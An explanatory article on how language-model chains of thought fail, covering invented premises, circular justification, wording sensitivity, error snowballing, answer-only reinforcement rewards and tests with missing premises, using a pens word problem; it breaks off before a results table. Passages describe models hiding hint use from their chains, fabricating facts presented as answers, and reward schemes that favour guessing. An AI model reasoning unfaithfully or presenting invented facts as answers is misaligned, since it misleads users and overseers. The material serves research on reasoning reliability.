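# How chain-of-thought reasoning fails: invented premises, circular justification and answers that change with the wording

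## What a chain of thought is and when a step is grounded

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model asked how many apples the cafeteria has now can reply with just a number, or it can first write that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9. Writing out the steps raises accuracy on many multi-step problems and lets a reader inspect them. But fluent steps can rely on a fact that nobody supplied, or assume the answer they are supposed to establish. A model may also solve a problem in one wording and get it wrong in another.

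### From worked examples to models that reason unasked

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight problems with step-by-step solutions before each new question, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM got about 18% correct when the examples gave only answers and about 57% when they included the steps. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

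The team also tried to find out what in the chain was helping. Accuracy was about the same as with no chain when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the benefit came from the content of steps written before the answer, which is some evidence that those models' answers depended on that content.

Then they read chains by hand. Of 50 that ended in a correct answer, 48 were logically and mathematically correct and two reached the answer by coincidence. This is reassuring mainly about grade-school problems. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a figure of 51.8% for invalid chains with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

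Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract a result. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples were still more accurate (93.0% and 48.7%), and the phrase did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

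Current models need neither device. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), to write a long chain without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists thinking as always on, and OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes the old instruction as unnecessary for reasoning models and sometimes a hindrance. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the instruction and found marginal gains, while the models took 20 to 80% longer.

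### A problem with a removable fact

One small problem is enough to show all three failures.

> Pens cost 3 dollars each. Maya pays 20 dollars for some pens and a notebook that costs 5 dollars. How many pens did she buy?

A good chain for it has two steps, and each has a short list of things it relies on:

- The pens together cost 15 dollars. (Relies on: Maya paid 20 dollars; the notebook cost 5.)
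- Maya bought 5 pens. (Relies on: the pens together cost 15 dollars; each cost 3.)

Without the notebook's price, the problem reduces to 3n + b = 20, where n is the number of pens and b is the missing price. Any n from 1 to 6 fits, with the notebook costing 17, 14, 11, 8, 5 or 2 dollars.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define this kind of defect exactly. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P, and let P′ be P with one premise removed. Then P′ and Q form a missing-premise problem if F(P, Q) contains exactly one answer and F(P′, Q) does not. In the pens example, the full premises entail the answer 5. Without the notebook's price, six answers are possible but none follows from the premises, so F(P′, Q) is empty. A good response would point out the missing price, give the range, or leave the answer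 as (20 − b)/3.

### Premises, validity, soundness

A premise is a statement that a step relies on but does not derive. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) adds that a step's premises must include only the earlier statements needed to verify it, and must be enough to do so. For the step "the pens together cost 15 dollars", the premises are the total and the notebook's price. The price of a pen is also in the question, but this step doesn't need it.

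A step is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, even if the premises are in fact false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. In the pens problem, "the notebook costs 2 dollars, so the pens cost 18" is also valid, whatever the notebook actually costs.

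A sound step is valid and has true premises. "The notebook costs 5 dollars, so the pens cost 15" is sound in the complete problem. Maya is fictional, so "true" here means true according to the question. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit. It divides a chain into base claims, which come with the task and are taken as correct, and derived claims, which the model writes. Its strictest standard, "hard soundness", requires every derived claim to follow with certainty from the claims before it.

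Their definition also distinguishes a claim that does not follow from a claim that is false, a difference readers easily miss. Nothing in the shortened pens problem contradicts "the notebook costs 2 dollars", but the claim doesn't follow from anything there, so a reader who looks only for false statements will overlook it.

### Grounded steps

A step is grounded if its support traces back to the question, accepted background knowledge or a stated assumption. "The pens together cost 15 dollars" is grounded in the complete problem because both of its premises are in the question. "If the notebook costs 2 dollars, Maya bought 6 pens" is grounded even in the shortened problem because the assumption is stated and the conclusion remains conditional on it. Without the "if", the 2-dollar price becomes an invented premise, which is a claim the chain uses as fact although it is neither in the question,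 nor derived, nor common knowledge.

A chain of thought can be sound without being grounded. Suppose a model given the shortened problem writes that the notebook costs 5 dollars and concludes that Maya bought 5 pens. If the notebook did cost 5 dollars, as in the original problem, then the premise is true and the inference is valid, but the model had no basis for the price. Grading by final answer would still reward this chain because the answer matches the key.

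"Accepted background knowledge" is the vague part of the definition. Even the good chain for the pens relies on some, such as that the shop charged no sales tax and that Maya bought nothing else. In one of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote for their prompts, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the answer states that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, a figure that is not in the question. That step is grounded only if the figure counts as common knowledge, or at least as something a reader could look up and confirm. Annotators disagree about much plainer cases. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement that a part of something is present in that thing, which is labelled a necessary step in one dataset and an unnecessary one in another.

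Papers also use these terms differently. Lee and Hockenmaier use "groundedness" more narrowly, for agreement with the query. Their example of an ungrounded step gives 1965 as the year of Einstein's death when the query gives 1955. If a step adds 42 to 16 and no earlier step explains the 42, their survey puts it under "coherence" instead, although the 42 may well be an invented premise.

### Faithfulness

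The properties described so far concern the text. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. (Lee and Hockenmaier note that many authors instead use the word to mean consistency with the query and the earlier steps.) *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats validity and faithfulness as separate targets for evaluation. The pen problem shows how they can differ. A model might have seen Maya's problem in training, recall the answer 5 and then write the two correct steps. That chain would be valid, sound and grounded but unfaithful, because the steps played no part in producing the answer.

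*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the chain, and unfaithful when the prompt influences it by a shortcut around the chain. This suggests testing whether the answer changes when the chain is altered. If "15 dollars" in Maya's chain is changed to "12 dollars", a model that relies on its written steps should now answer 4. If it still answers 5, it may not have used the chain, or it may have noticed the change and corrected it, so a single trial is weak evidence. Other tests plant a hint in the prompt. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), language models frequently answer in line with such a hint without mentioning it in their chains.

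### The chain as a graph

The list of dependencies for Maya's problem can be drawn as a small graph, with a dot for each statement and an arrow from each step to every statement it relies on. Every path along the arrows from "Maya bought 5 pens" ends at a statement in the question.

In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) evaluate mathematical reasoning using graphs of this kind, with conclusions as the dots and justifications as the arrows, though they draw the arrows the other way, from premise to conclusion. They point out that a justification may be latent, because a model often writes only the conclusion. A reader then has to supply the missing arrows, and two careful readers may draw different ones.

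Here is a chain for the shortened problem that invents the price:

> The notebook costs 2 dollars. 20 − 2 = 18, and 18 ÷ 3 = 6. Maya bought 6 pens.

The arithmetic is right, but one path of arrows back from the answer ends at "the notebook costs 2 dollars", which is not in the question. In the graph, an invented premise is a statement that has no arrow leading out of it and does not appear in the question.

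And here is one that derives the price from the answer it wants:

> The notebook must cost 5 dollars, because 5 pens come to 15 dollars and 20 − 15 = 5. So the pens cost 20 − 5 = 15 dollars, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. Maya bought 5 pens.

The chain derives the number of pens from the price of the notebook, which it derives from the number of pens. This is a circular justification, a path of arrows that leads from the conclusion back to itself. The chain works just as well with 4 in place of 5: the notebook costs 8 dollars, the pens cost 12, and Maya bought 4. Since the same reasoning works for all six numbers, it doesn't support any of them.

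A valid argument can still be circular, because any claim follows from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* therefore classifies begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one. The conclusion follows, but the argument gives no reason to believe it.

Formal systems rule out circular reasoning from the start. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) represents computer-checkable proofs as directed acyclic graphs, whose arrows never form a loop, so no expression can be derived from itself. Zhang and colleagues assume the same condition for language models. Mukherjee and colleagues let a step take its premises only from earlier steps, which makes loops impossible. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but they mean that a circular chain won't appear as a circle in the graph. In the chain above, "5 pens" appears near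 the start without support and again at the end as the result. If the two occurrences are treated as separate dots, the first looks like an ordinary invented premise. The loop becomes visible only when the reader merges statements that assert the same thing, which takes some judgement when the wording differs.

A step can rely on the answer without being circular, as long as the answer doesn't depend on that step. In the complete problem, for example, a model may finish by checking that 5 pens cost 15 dollars and the notebook costs 5, for a total of 20.

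### Slips and misreadings

Many wrong chains have none of these faults. If a model writes that 20 − 5 = 14, every step still traces back to the question, and only the calculation is wrong. If it takes the 20 dollars as the price of the pens alone, it has misread the question. Comparing the step with the question exposes a misreading because the two conflict. When a price is invented, the comparison shows only that the question doesn't give it. You et al. count a miscopied number (3/5 where the problem has 2/5) as "ungrounded", which fits their definition but groups misreadings with inventions.

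A chain can also leave out a condition it needs. Zhang and colleagues ask how many integers k between −300 and 300 give the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k exactly one real solution. The logarithm requires x to be greater than 1, which eliminates one of the two roots, so the answer is 300. One faulty chain omits this requirement, keeps both roots, and arrives at 0.

A fault of any kind can carry over into later steps that depend on it. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step an "accumulation error" when it is valid in itself but has a faulty premise. In the chain with the 2-dollar notebook, both calculations are faulty only because they use that price, so someone counting bad steps would count three even though the model made one mistake.

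Older error counts don't separate these cases. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that ended in wrong answers. They attributed 46% to minor mistakes, such as a calculator error or one missing step, and 54% to major errors of understanding or coherence. Both invented premises and misreadings could fall into the second group.

### The same problem in other words

Paraphrase sensitivity is not a property that any single chain can have. Take a rewording of the complete problem:

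> Maya spent 20 dollars. She bought a notebook for 5 dollars and spent the rest on pens at 3 dollars each. How many pens did she buy?

The answer is still 5. If a model answers 5 to the original and 4 to this version, the second chain contains a mistake. But this doesn't show that the wording caused it. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model might have answered 5 once and 4 once if asked the original question twice. Paraphrase sensitivity is how much more the answers disagree across wordings than across repeated runs of one wording, and estimating it takes many chains.

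The rewording also has to keep the original meaning. "Maya spent 20 dollars on pens and bought a notebook for 5" changes the problem despite its similar wording, because the pens alone now cost 20 dollars, which is not divisible by 3. A different answer to this version is not a mistake in reading.

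## Why token-by-token generation produces unsupported steps

A language model writes a chain of thought the same way it writes anything else. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a question q and an output of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

> P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

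The model generates the chain of thought before the answer, and each token's probability depends on the question and everything written before it. None of these probabilities measures whether a step is supported. Training can make a model less likely to write claims that the question doesn't support, but token-by-token generation doesn't guarantee this.

Take the pens problem without the notebook's price, and suppose a model has just written "The notebook costs". With made-up numbers, it might give "2" a probability of 0.25, "5" a probability of 0.3, and spread the rest over other prices and phrases like "an unknown amount". Say it draws "2". After that, "20 − 2 =" makes 18 almost certain and "18 ÷ 3 =" makes 6 almost certain. If the remaining tokens have a combined probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23. Nearly all the uncertainty sat at one token,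 and the text after it reads as confidently as if the price had come from the question. For the later factors, the invented 2 and the given 20 are both just earlier text. (The same feedback can trap a model in repeating itself.)

### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer will then make false claims to support it. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any working, and then justified that answer. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and factorised it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly said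 that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

When the team showed each model its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Lack of knowledge therefore explains only a minority of these claims.

Asking for the steps first eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But the chains that still failed showed the same pattern at a later step. In one, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had two, then chose the one that didn't exist.

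Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers from small open models. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. The title overstates this result, because larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29, while the chance after an unsupported one (calculated by multiplying by the ratios) fell more slowly, from about 0.8 to about 0.5. Chakrabarti also found that the model's uncertainty about the next token spiked at the first unsupported claim and then halved within a single token, much as in the made-up example with the notebook.

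### Do errors doom long chains?

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of getting 50 steps right in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 200 steps, it is under 2%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states two conditions that the calculation needs. The error rate must be the same at every step, whatever happened before, and the model must never correct itself. If a model repairs 90% of its errors before they do damage, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.02 to 0.002 per step, and the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.998⁵⁰, or 0.905. The length at which a chain has even odds of success, ln 0.5 ÷ ln p for a per-step success rate p, rises from about 34 steps to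 about 346. This calculation is still optimistic because it treats errors as independent, and a model that misreads a question may well misread it again when it checks.

The condition of a constant error rate fails too. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones at a chosen rate and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, even though the test scored each update separately and didn't penalise a wrong starting total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same weakness. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found large differences between models when it compared accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. The correlation between the two was 0.73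 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's initial reliability on a puzzle was a poor predictor of how it would do after the errors.

In the running-total test, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that each turn started afresh because the thinking from earlier turns was gone. If the second explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about mistakes inside a single chain. But in a separate test of single turns, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy. If it never corrected a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps to do that. Addition is an easy case, though, because a model could in principle do much of it in parallel.

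A wrong step need not be fatal, then, and a model of reasoning can allow for degrees of error. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, write the error after step k as

> eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here α is how relevant the step's sub-question is to the problem, γ is how far the result shifts the model's current belief, and ε is random noise in the result. A relevant sub-question shrinks the error carried over from earlier steps, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (negative α) enlarges it. The team derives that the expected error first falls and then rises as a chain gets longer. The rise depends on how the quality of the sub-questions varies. If α and γ are constant, the noise levels off. In the team's tests, reasoning models from early 2025 were worse than ordinary ones at working out hidden game rules.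 On one chess rule they scored under 25%, against 55 to 65% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is not quite fair because the reasoning models included a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Inserting errors on purpose

Two experiments from 2026 put errors into chains and let the models carry on. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models a GSM8K question with a partial solution and altered the last step of that solution in one of five ways. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a clean partial solution:

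| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18 | −58 | −25 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed unit | −9 | −33 | −20 | −8 | −2 |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | −3 | −7 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Steps left out | −2 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks added | 0 | −6 | −4 | 0 | +1 |

Wrong arithmetic did the most damage, mostly to small models. In one problem, the altered step gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the altered step was 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash labeled the 89 a typo and recomputed the result.

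The paper's abstract reports that altering units causes a loss of 20 to 30 points for the largest models, but its table shows a loss of 1 to 8. The altered step can also be true, since 10 × 16 minutes is 9,600 seconds. Some questions don't specify a unit for the answer, so part of the loss may come from the grading.

A false statement in a prompt can also lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model doesn't use the statement. Ministral 8B was given a problem about squats and told that its author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. It didn't use that equation, but it treated the daily increase as if it were itself growing, and answered 60 instead of 45.

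Those partial solutions came from the dataset, but in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered chains that the models had written themselves. They used nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic that all nine had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph of Wikipedia, the opening of a chain on another subject, and a paraphrase of everything so far. The model then continued from there eight times. They counted it as robust on that problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

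Most of them recovered, though the smallest model did so least often. Changes near the start of a chain did more harm than later ones. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it took over chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it was robust on 67%, hardly better than the 65% it reached on its own chains.

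These rates probably make the model look better than it is. The model could already solve every problem, and another model had written the false steps, so they may have stood out more than the model's own mistakes would.

The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in the maths results, even though it contained no error. The team attributes this to a loss of expressed doubt. In untouched chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning ("wait", "let me check"). That share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paraphrase, it fell to about 8%, because the rewriting had removed the hesitations and the models continued in the more assertive style. Many chains also became much shorter.

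A model can't delete a false step, but expressing doubt plausibly helps because it changes what the model is likely to write next. After a confident "so the notebook costs 2 dollars", the most likely continuation is a subtraction, but if the model writes "wait" instead, it becomes much more likely to recheck the question.

To test this, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" right after each change on the logic problems. This raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the change was an unrelated chain inserted at the 10% point, but by only about one point when it was a wrong step or a false fact. So adding the word works well for bringing a model back to the subject, but there is only weak evidence that it helps the model find a specific error. Loss of doubt also doesn't fully explain the harm from paraphrasing, because the paraphrase rewrote the whole chain up to that point,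 while the other changes affected a single step.

### Patterns from the training data

A broader explanation is that a chain of thought only looks like reasoning, and the model reproduces the kinds of chains it saw in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) open *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with an example in which they asked Google's Gemini whether the US was founded in a leap year or a normal year. Gemini replied that 1776 is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, so it's a leap year, and then concluded that the US was founded in a normal year. Each sentence is typical of an answer to such a question, but the conclusion contradicts the step before it.

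To control what the models had seen, the team trained small models from scratch on puzzles with four-letter strings. One operation moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moved the last letter to the front. Each puzzle combined two operations, and the chain of thought showed the string after the first operation. On combinations from its training, the model got 100% of chains completely right. When it was trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which used the same operation twice, it got 0.01% right. It wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but then gave the wrong answer. It also failed completely on strings of three or five letters.

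Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage", but their models are limited evidence for so broad a claim. The default model had four layers with a width of 32, or roughly 50,000 weights besides its vocabulary table, and was trained only on letter puzzles. Other sizes gave similar results, but more weights don't make up for such narrow training. Training on only three combinations does little to teach a model the general idea of doing one thing and then another. A tiny amount of further training on unfamiliar combinations was also enough for the model to learn them.

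Later evidence from reasoning models is mixed, but most of it contradicts the strong version of the claim. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved the leap-year question in a quick test for The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, though one question proves little. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) is more informative. It tested models trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models also solved puzzles with more numbers than in training, and puzzles that needed expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills once it has learned them individually, whereas supervised training on the combined tasks tends to produce memorisation.

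In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on single operations brought only marginal gains on long sequences of the same operation. Familiar patterns also still influence much larger models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing one phrase in an elementary problem could reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both early reasoning models, by 60%.

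So models can go beyond their training data, but they still tend to favor familiar continuations when the question calls for something else. The invented notebook price fits this pattern. Most textbook problems supply every number, so a solution that states a price is more familiar than one that points out the price is missing. A model may need training on incomplete problems before it will ask for the missing number.

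### When only the answer counts

The letter puzzles also produced the opposite mismatch, with correct answers following wrong steps. A model trained to shift letters along the alphabet and then move the last letter was asked to do the two in reverse order. All its answers were right because the order doesn't affect the result, but all its intermediate strings were wrong, which grading only the answers would have missed.

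Much of the training of reasoning models works like that grader. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program compares each final answer with the key. Training then makes the solutions with right answers more likely. In the simplest version, it adjusts the model in proportion to

> A × [log P(x₁ | q) + log P(x₂ | q, x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

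where A is the solution's reward minus the average reward of the attempts. The logarithm has turned the product of token probabilities into a sum, and every token in it has the same multiplier. If the answer is right, an invented premise gets the same encouragement as the steps that did the work. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, point out that flawed reasoning can earn the maximum reward by accident. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of magnets. The model described one pair as attracting, although the picture showed two south poles facing each other, and still picked the correct option.

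Correct answers often come with flawed reasoning, at least early in training. *FAPO* (2025) found that 20 to 40% of correct answers from various models had flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The share fell during training, even though nothing penalised the flaws directly.

The fall makes sense if sound steps lead to right answers more often than flawed steps do. If sound chains succeed 95% of the time and chains with an invented premise 40%, for example, answer-only reward will favour the sound chains on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of improvement, using a measure that counts a success only if the steps and the answer are both correct. The effect weakens as the difference in success rates shrinks, which happens when the invented fact is usually true or a multiple-choice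 question makes guessing easy. There is no effect if the flaw never changes the answer, as with the reversed letter operations.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term "Miracle Steps" for a persistent flaw of this kind, in which a correct answer appears without a valid derivation. A reward that also graded the reasoning cut the number of Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewarding only the answer does not require the steps to be faithful.

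## Facts made up to fill a gap in the question

Without the notebook's price, the pens problem has no single answer, but models often give one anyway. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate*, describe how this usually happens. The model writes that it needs some fact, typically in the first half of its response. Then it writes something like "let us assume", picks a value and keeps calculating. By the end, it presents the result as the answer to the original question. For the pens, that might look like this:

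> To find the number of pens, we need the price of the notebook, which isn't in the problem. Let us assume the notebook costs 2 dollars. Then the pens cost 20 − 2 = 18 dollars, and 18 ÷ 3 = 6. Maya bought 6 pens.

Nothing is wrong until the last sentence, which drops the condition that the notebook costs 2 dollars.

Some chains contain neither a doubt about the question nor a stated assumption. Qiu and colleagues deleted the sentence describing an integer from a problem, then asked a small model for the sum of the remainders when that integer is divided by 3 and by 5. The model added up every possible remainder (0 to 2 for division by 3, and 0 to 4 for division by 5) and answered 15. They told it three times that this was wrong, and each time it gave 15 again.

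A model can fail to notice the gap, or it can notice and answer anyway. In early 2025, Fan and colleagues found mostly the second kind of failure. On grade-school problems with a missing number, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about whether the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its chains, on average at about the second step, but it declined to answer only 16.5% of the problems. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the complete versions. When the team asked it "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

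But reasoning models express doubt about nearly everything, so 95.5% probably overstates how often DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only chains that explicitly recognised missing or ambiguous information. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, did this in 52.9% of cases and declined to answer in 21.1%. It answered anyway in 60% of the cases where it had recognised the gap.

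### When an assumption is acceptable

Making an assumption isn't a mistake in itself. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort responses to incomplete questions into five types, and give each a reward for training and a score for testing. Applied to the pens problem, they look like this:

| Response | Example | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | "Maya bought 6 pens." | −1.0 | 0 |
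| Stated assumption with a definite answer | "I'll assume the notebook cost 2 dollars. Maya bought 6 pens." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Declining | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "If the notebook cost b dollars, she bought (20 − b)/3 pens." | 0.6 | 75 |
| Asking | "How much did the notebook cost?" | 1.0 | 100 |

A stated assumption at least lets the reader see where the 6 came from. The conditional answer is more useful because it works for any price, and the reader can fill in the right one later.

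The ranking is a judgment, and it won't suit every situation. If nobody is available to reply, a formula is more useful than a question. Some assumptions are ordinary enough that a model should just make them, such as that the shop charged no sales tax. A reasonable test is to swap the assumed fact for another plausible one and see whether the answer changes. If the notebook costs 5 dollars instead of 2, the answer changes from 6 pens to 5, so the model has to state the price next to the answer. Whether Maya paid in cash doesn't affect the answer, so the model can leave it out.

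### Making a question unanswerable

To test for invented premises, researchers usually take ordinary problems and remove something necessary. Qiu and colleagues automated this in four steps:

1. Split the problem into sentences.
2. Pick a sentence at random from those that contain a digit and aren't the question itself.
3. Delete it, and ask a language model whether the remaining problem is solvable.
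4. If it isn't, keep the shortened problem together with the deleted sentence. If it is, label the sentence redundant.

This produced two sets: GSM8K-Insufficient, with 865 problems from the grade-school maths set GSM8K, and MetaMATH-Insufficient, with 1,130 from another collection called MetaMATH. Keeping the deleted sentence is useful because it can later serve as the reply when a model asks for the missing fact.

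Deleting a whole sentence from a problem can make the gap too obvious. The sentence with the notebook's price also contains the 20 dollars, so deleting it would leave only "Pens cost 3 dollars each. How many pens did she buy?" Fan and colleagues instead removed single numerical conditions and checked the results by hand. They also made easier tests by attaching the question from one problem to the text of another, so that a story about cookies ended by asking how many pencils someone had. GPT-4o declined 96.3% of these mismatched questions, but only 46.9% of the GSM8K problems with a missing number and 15.4% of the competition problems with a missing condition. Scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

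Sometimes the altered problem still has an answer. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unanswerable, and two of the three researchers reviewed a random sample. They judged about 87% of the sampled rewrites correct, but had agreed only moderately before discussing the cases.

Other items are debatable. One of Tong and colleagues' problems defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, for n less than 10, and asks for 11. Strictly, this has no answer because 11 is outside the range. But a sensible person might well extend the definition and answer 28, since the factors of 11 add up to 12 and the factors of 12 add up to 28.

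### Two measures

The premise detection rate is the share of incomplete problems that a model identifies as incomplete. Researchers measure this differently. Qiu and colleagues require the model to answer "insufficient information". Gu and colleagues count any mention of the gap in the model's chain of thought, and they separately report how often the model declines to answer.

Qiu and colleagues also define the GapRatio, the share of a response that comes after the first sign of doubt:

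> GapRatio = (total tokens − position of the first expression of doubt) ÷ total tokens

If a model first expresses doubt at token 100 of a 400-token response, the GapRatio is 75%. In preliminary tests, GapRatios were above 47.7% and detection rates were below 41%.

The GapRatio is a better measure of wasted text than of invented premises. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented anything. In the paper's example, Lani baked 55 cookies and the question is how many were in each jar. The model writes early on that it doesn't know the number of jars. It considers 5 jars, which would make 11 cookies in each, but rejects this as an unsupported assumption. After going back and forth, it correctly concludes that there isn't enough information. A useful formula written after the first doubt would also raise the ratio, and a model could lower it by expressing doubt later. If a model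 invents a premise without expressing any doubt, there is no point from which to measure the ratio.

### Training a model to ask

Reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to ask for a missing number. Qiu and colleagues' method, Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning (GRIL), makes asking pay. Training takes the form of a conversation of up to four turns. If the model answers an incomplete problem, the training program replies that the answer is incorrect and invites another try. If the model replies "insufficient information", the program supplies the deleted sentence and the model can solve the problem. The reward for an incomplete problem is

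> R = 0.3 × D × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × S

Here D is the reward for detecting the gap, n is the number of turns the model used before doing so, and S is the reward for a correct final answer. Half of the training problems are complete, and on those the model earns S for a correct answer and loses 2 for a needless request.

Suppose D and S are both 1. A model that asks immediately and then solves the problem gets a reward of 1. If it first makes up an answer and asks on the next turn, it gets 0.85. Asking late lowers the reward by only 0.15, while asking needlessly lowers it by 2, so a model that isn't sure whether it needs to ask does better to guess first. That works in training because the program always rejects the made-up answer, but a real user might believe it.

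The team tested four small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives the detection rate on GSM8K-Insufficient, followed by the share of problems the model eventually solved, both in percent. The models in the "supervised" column learned by imitating example conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

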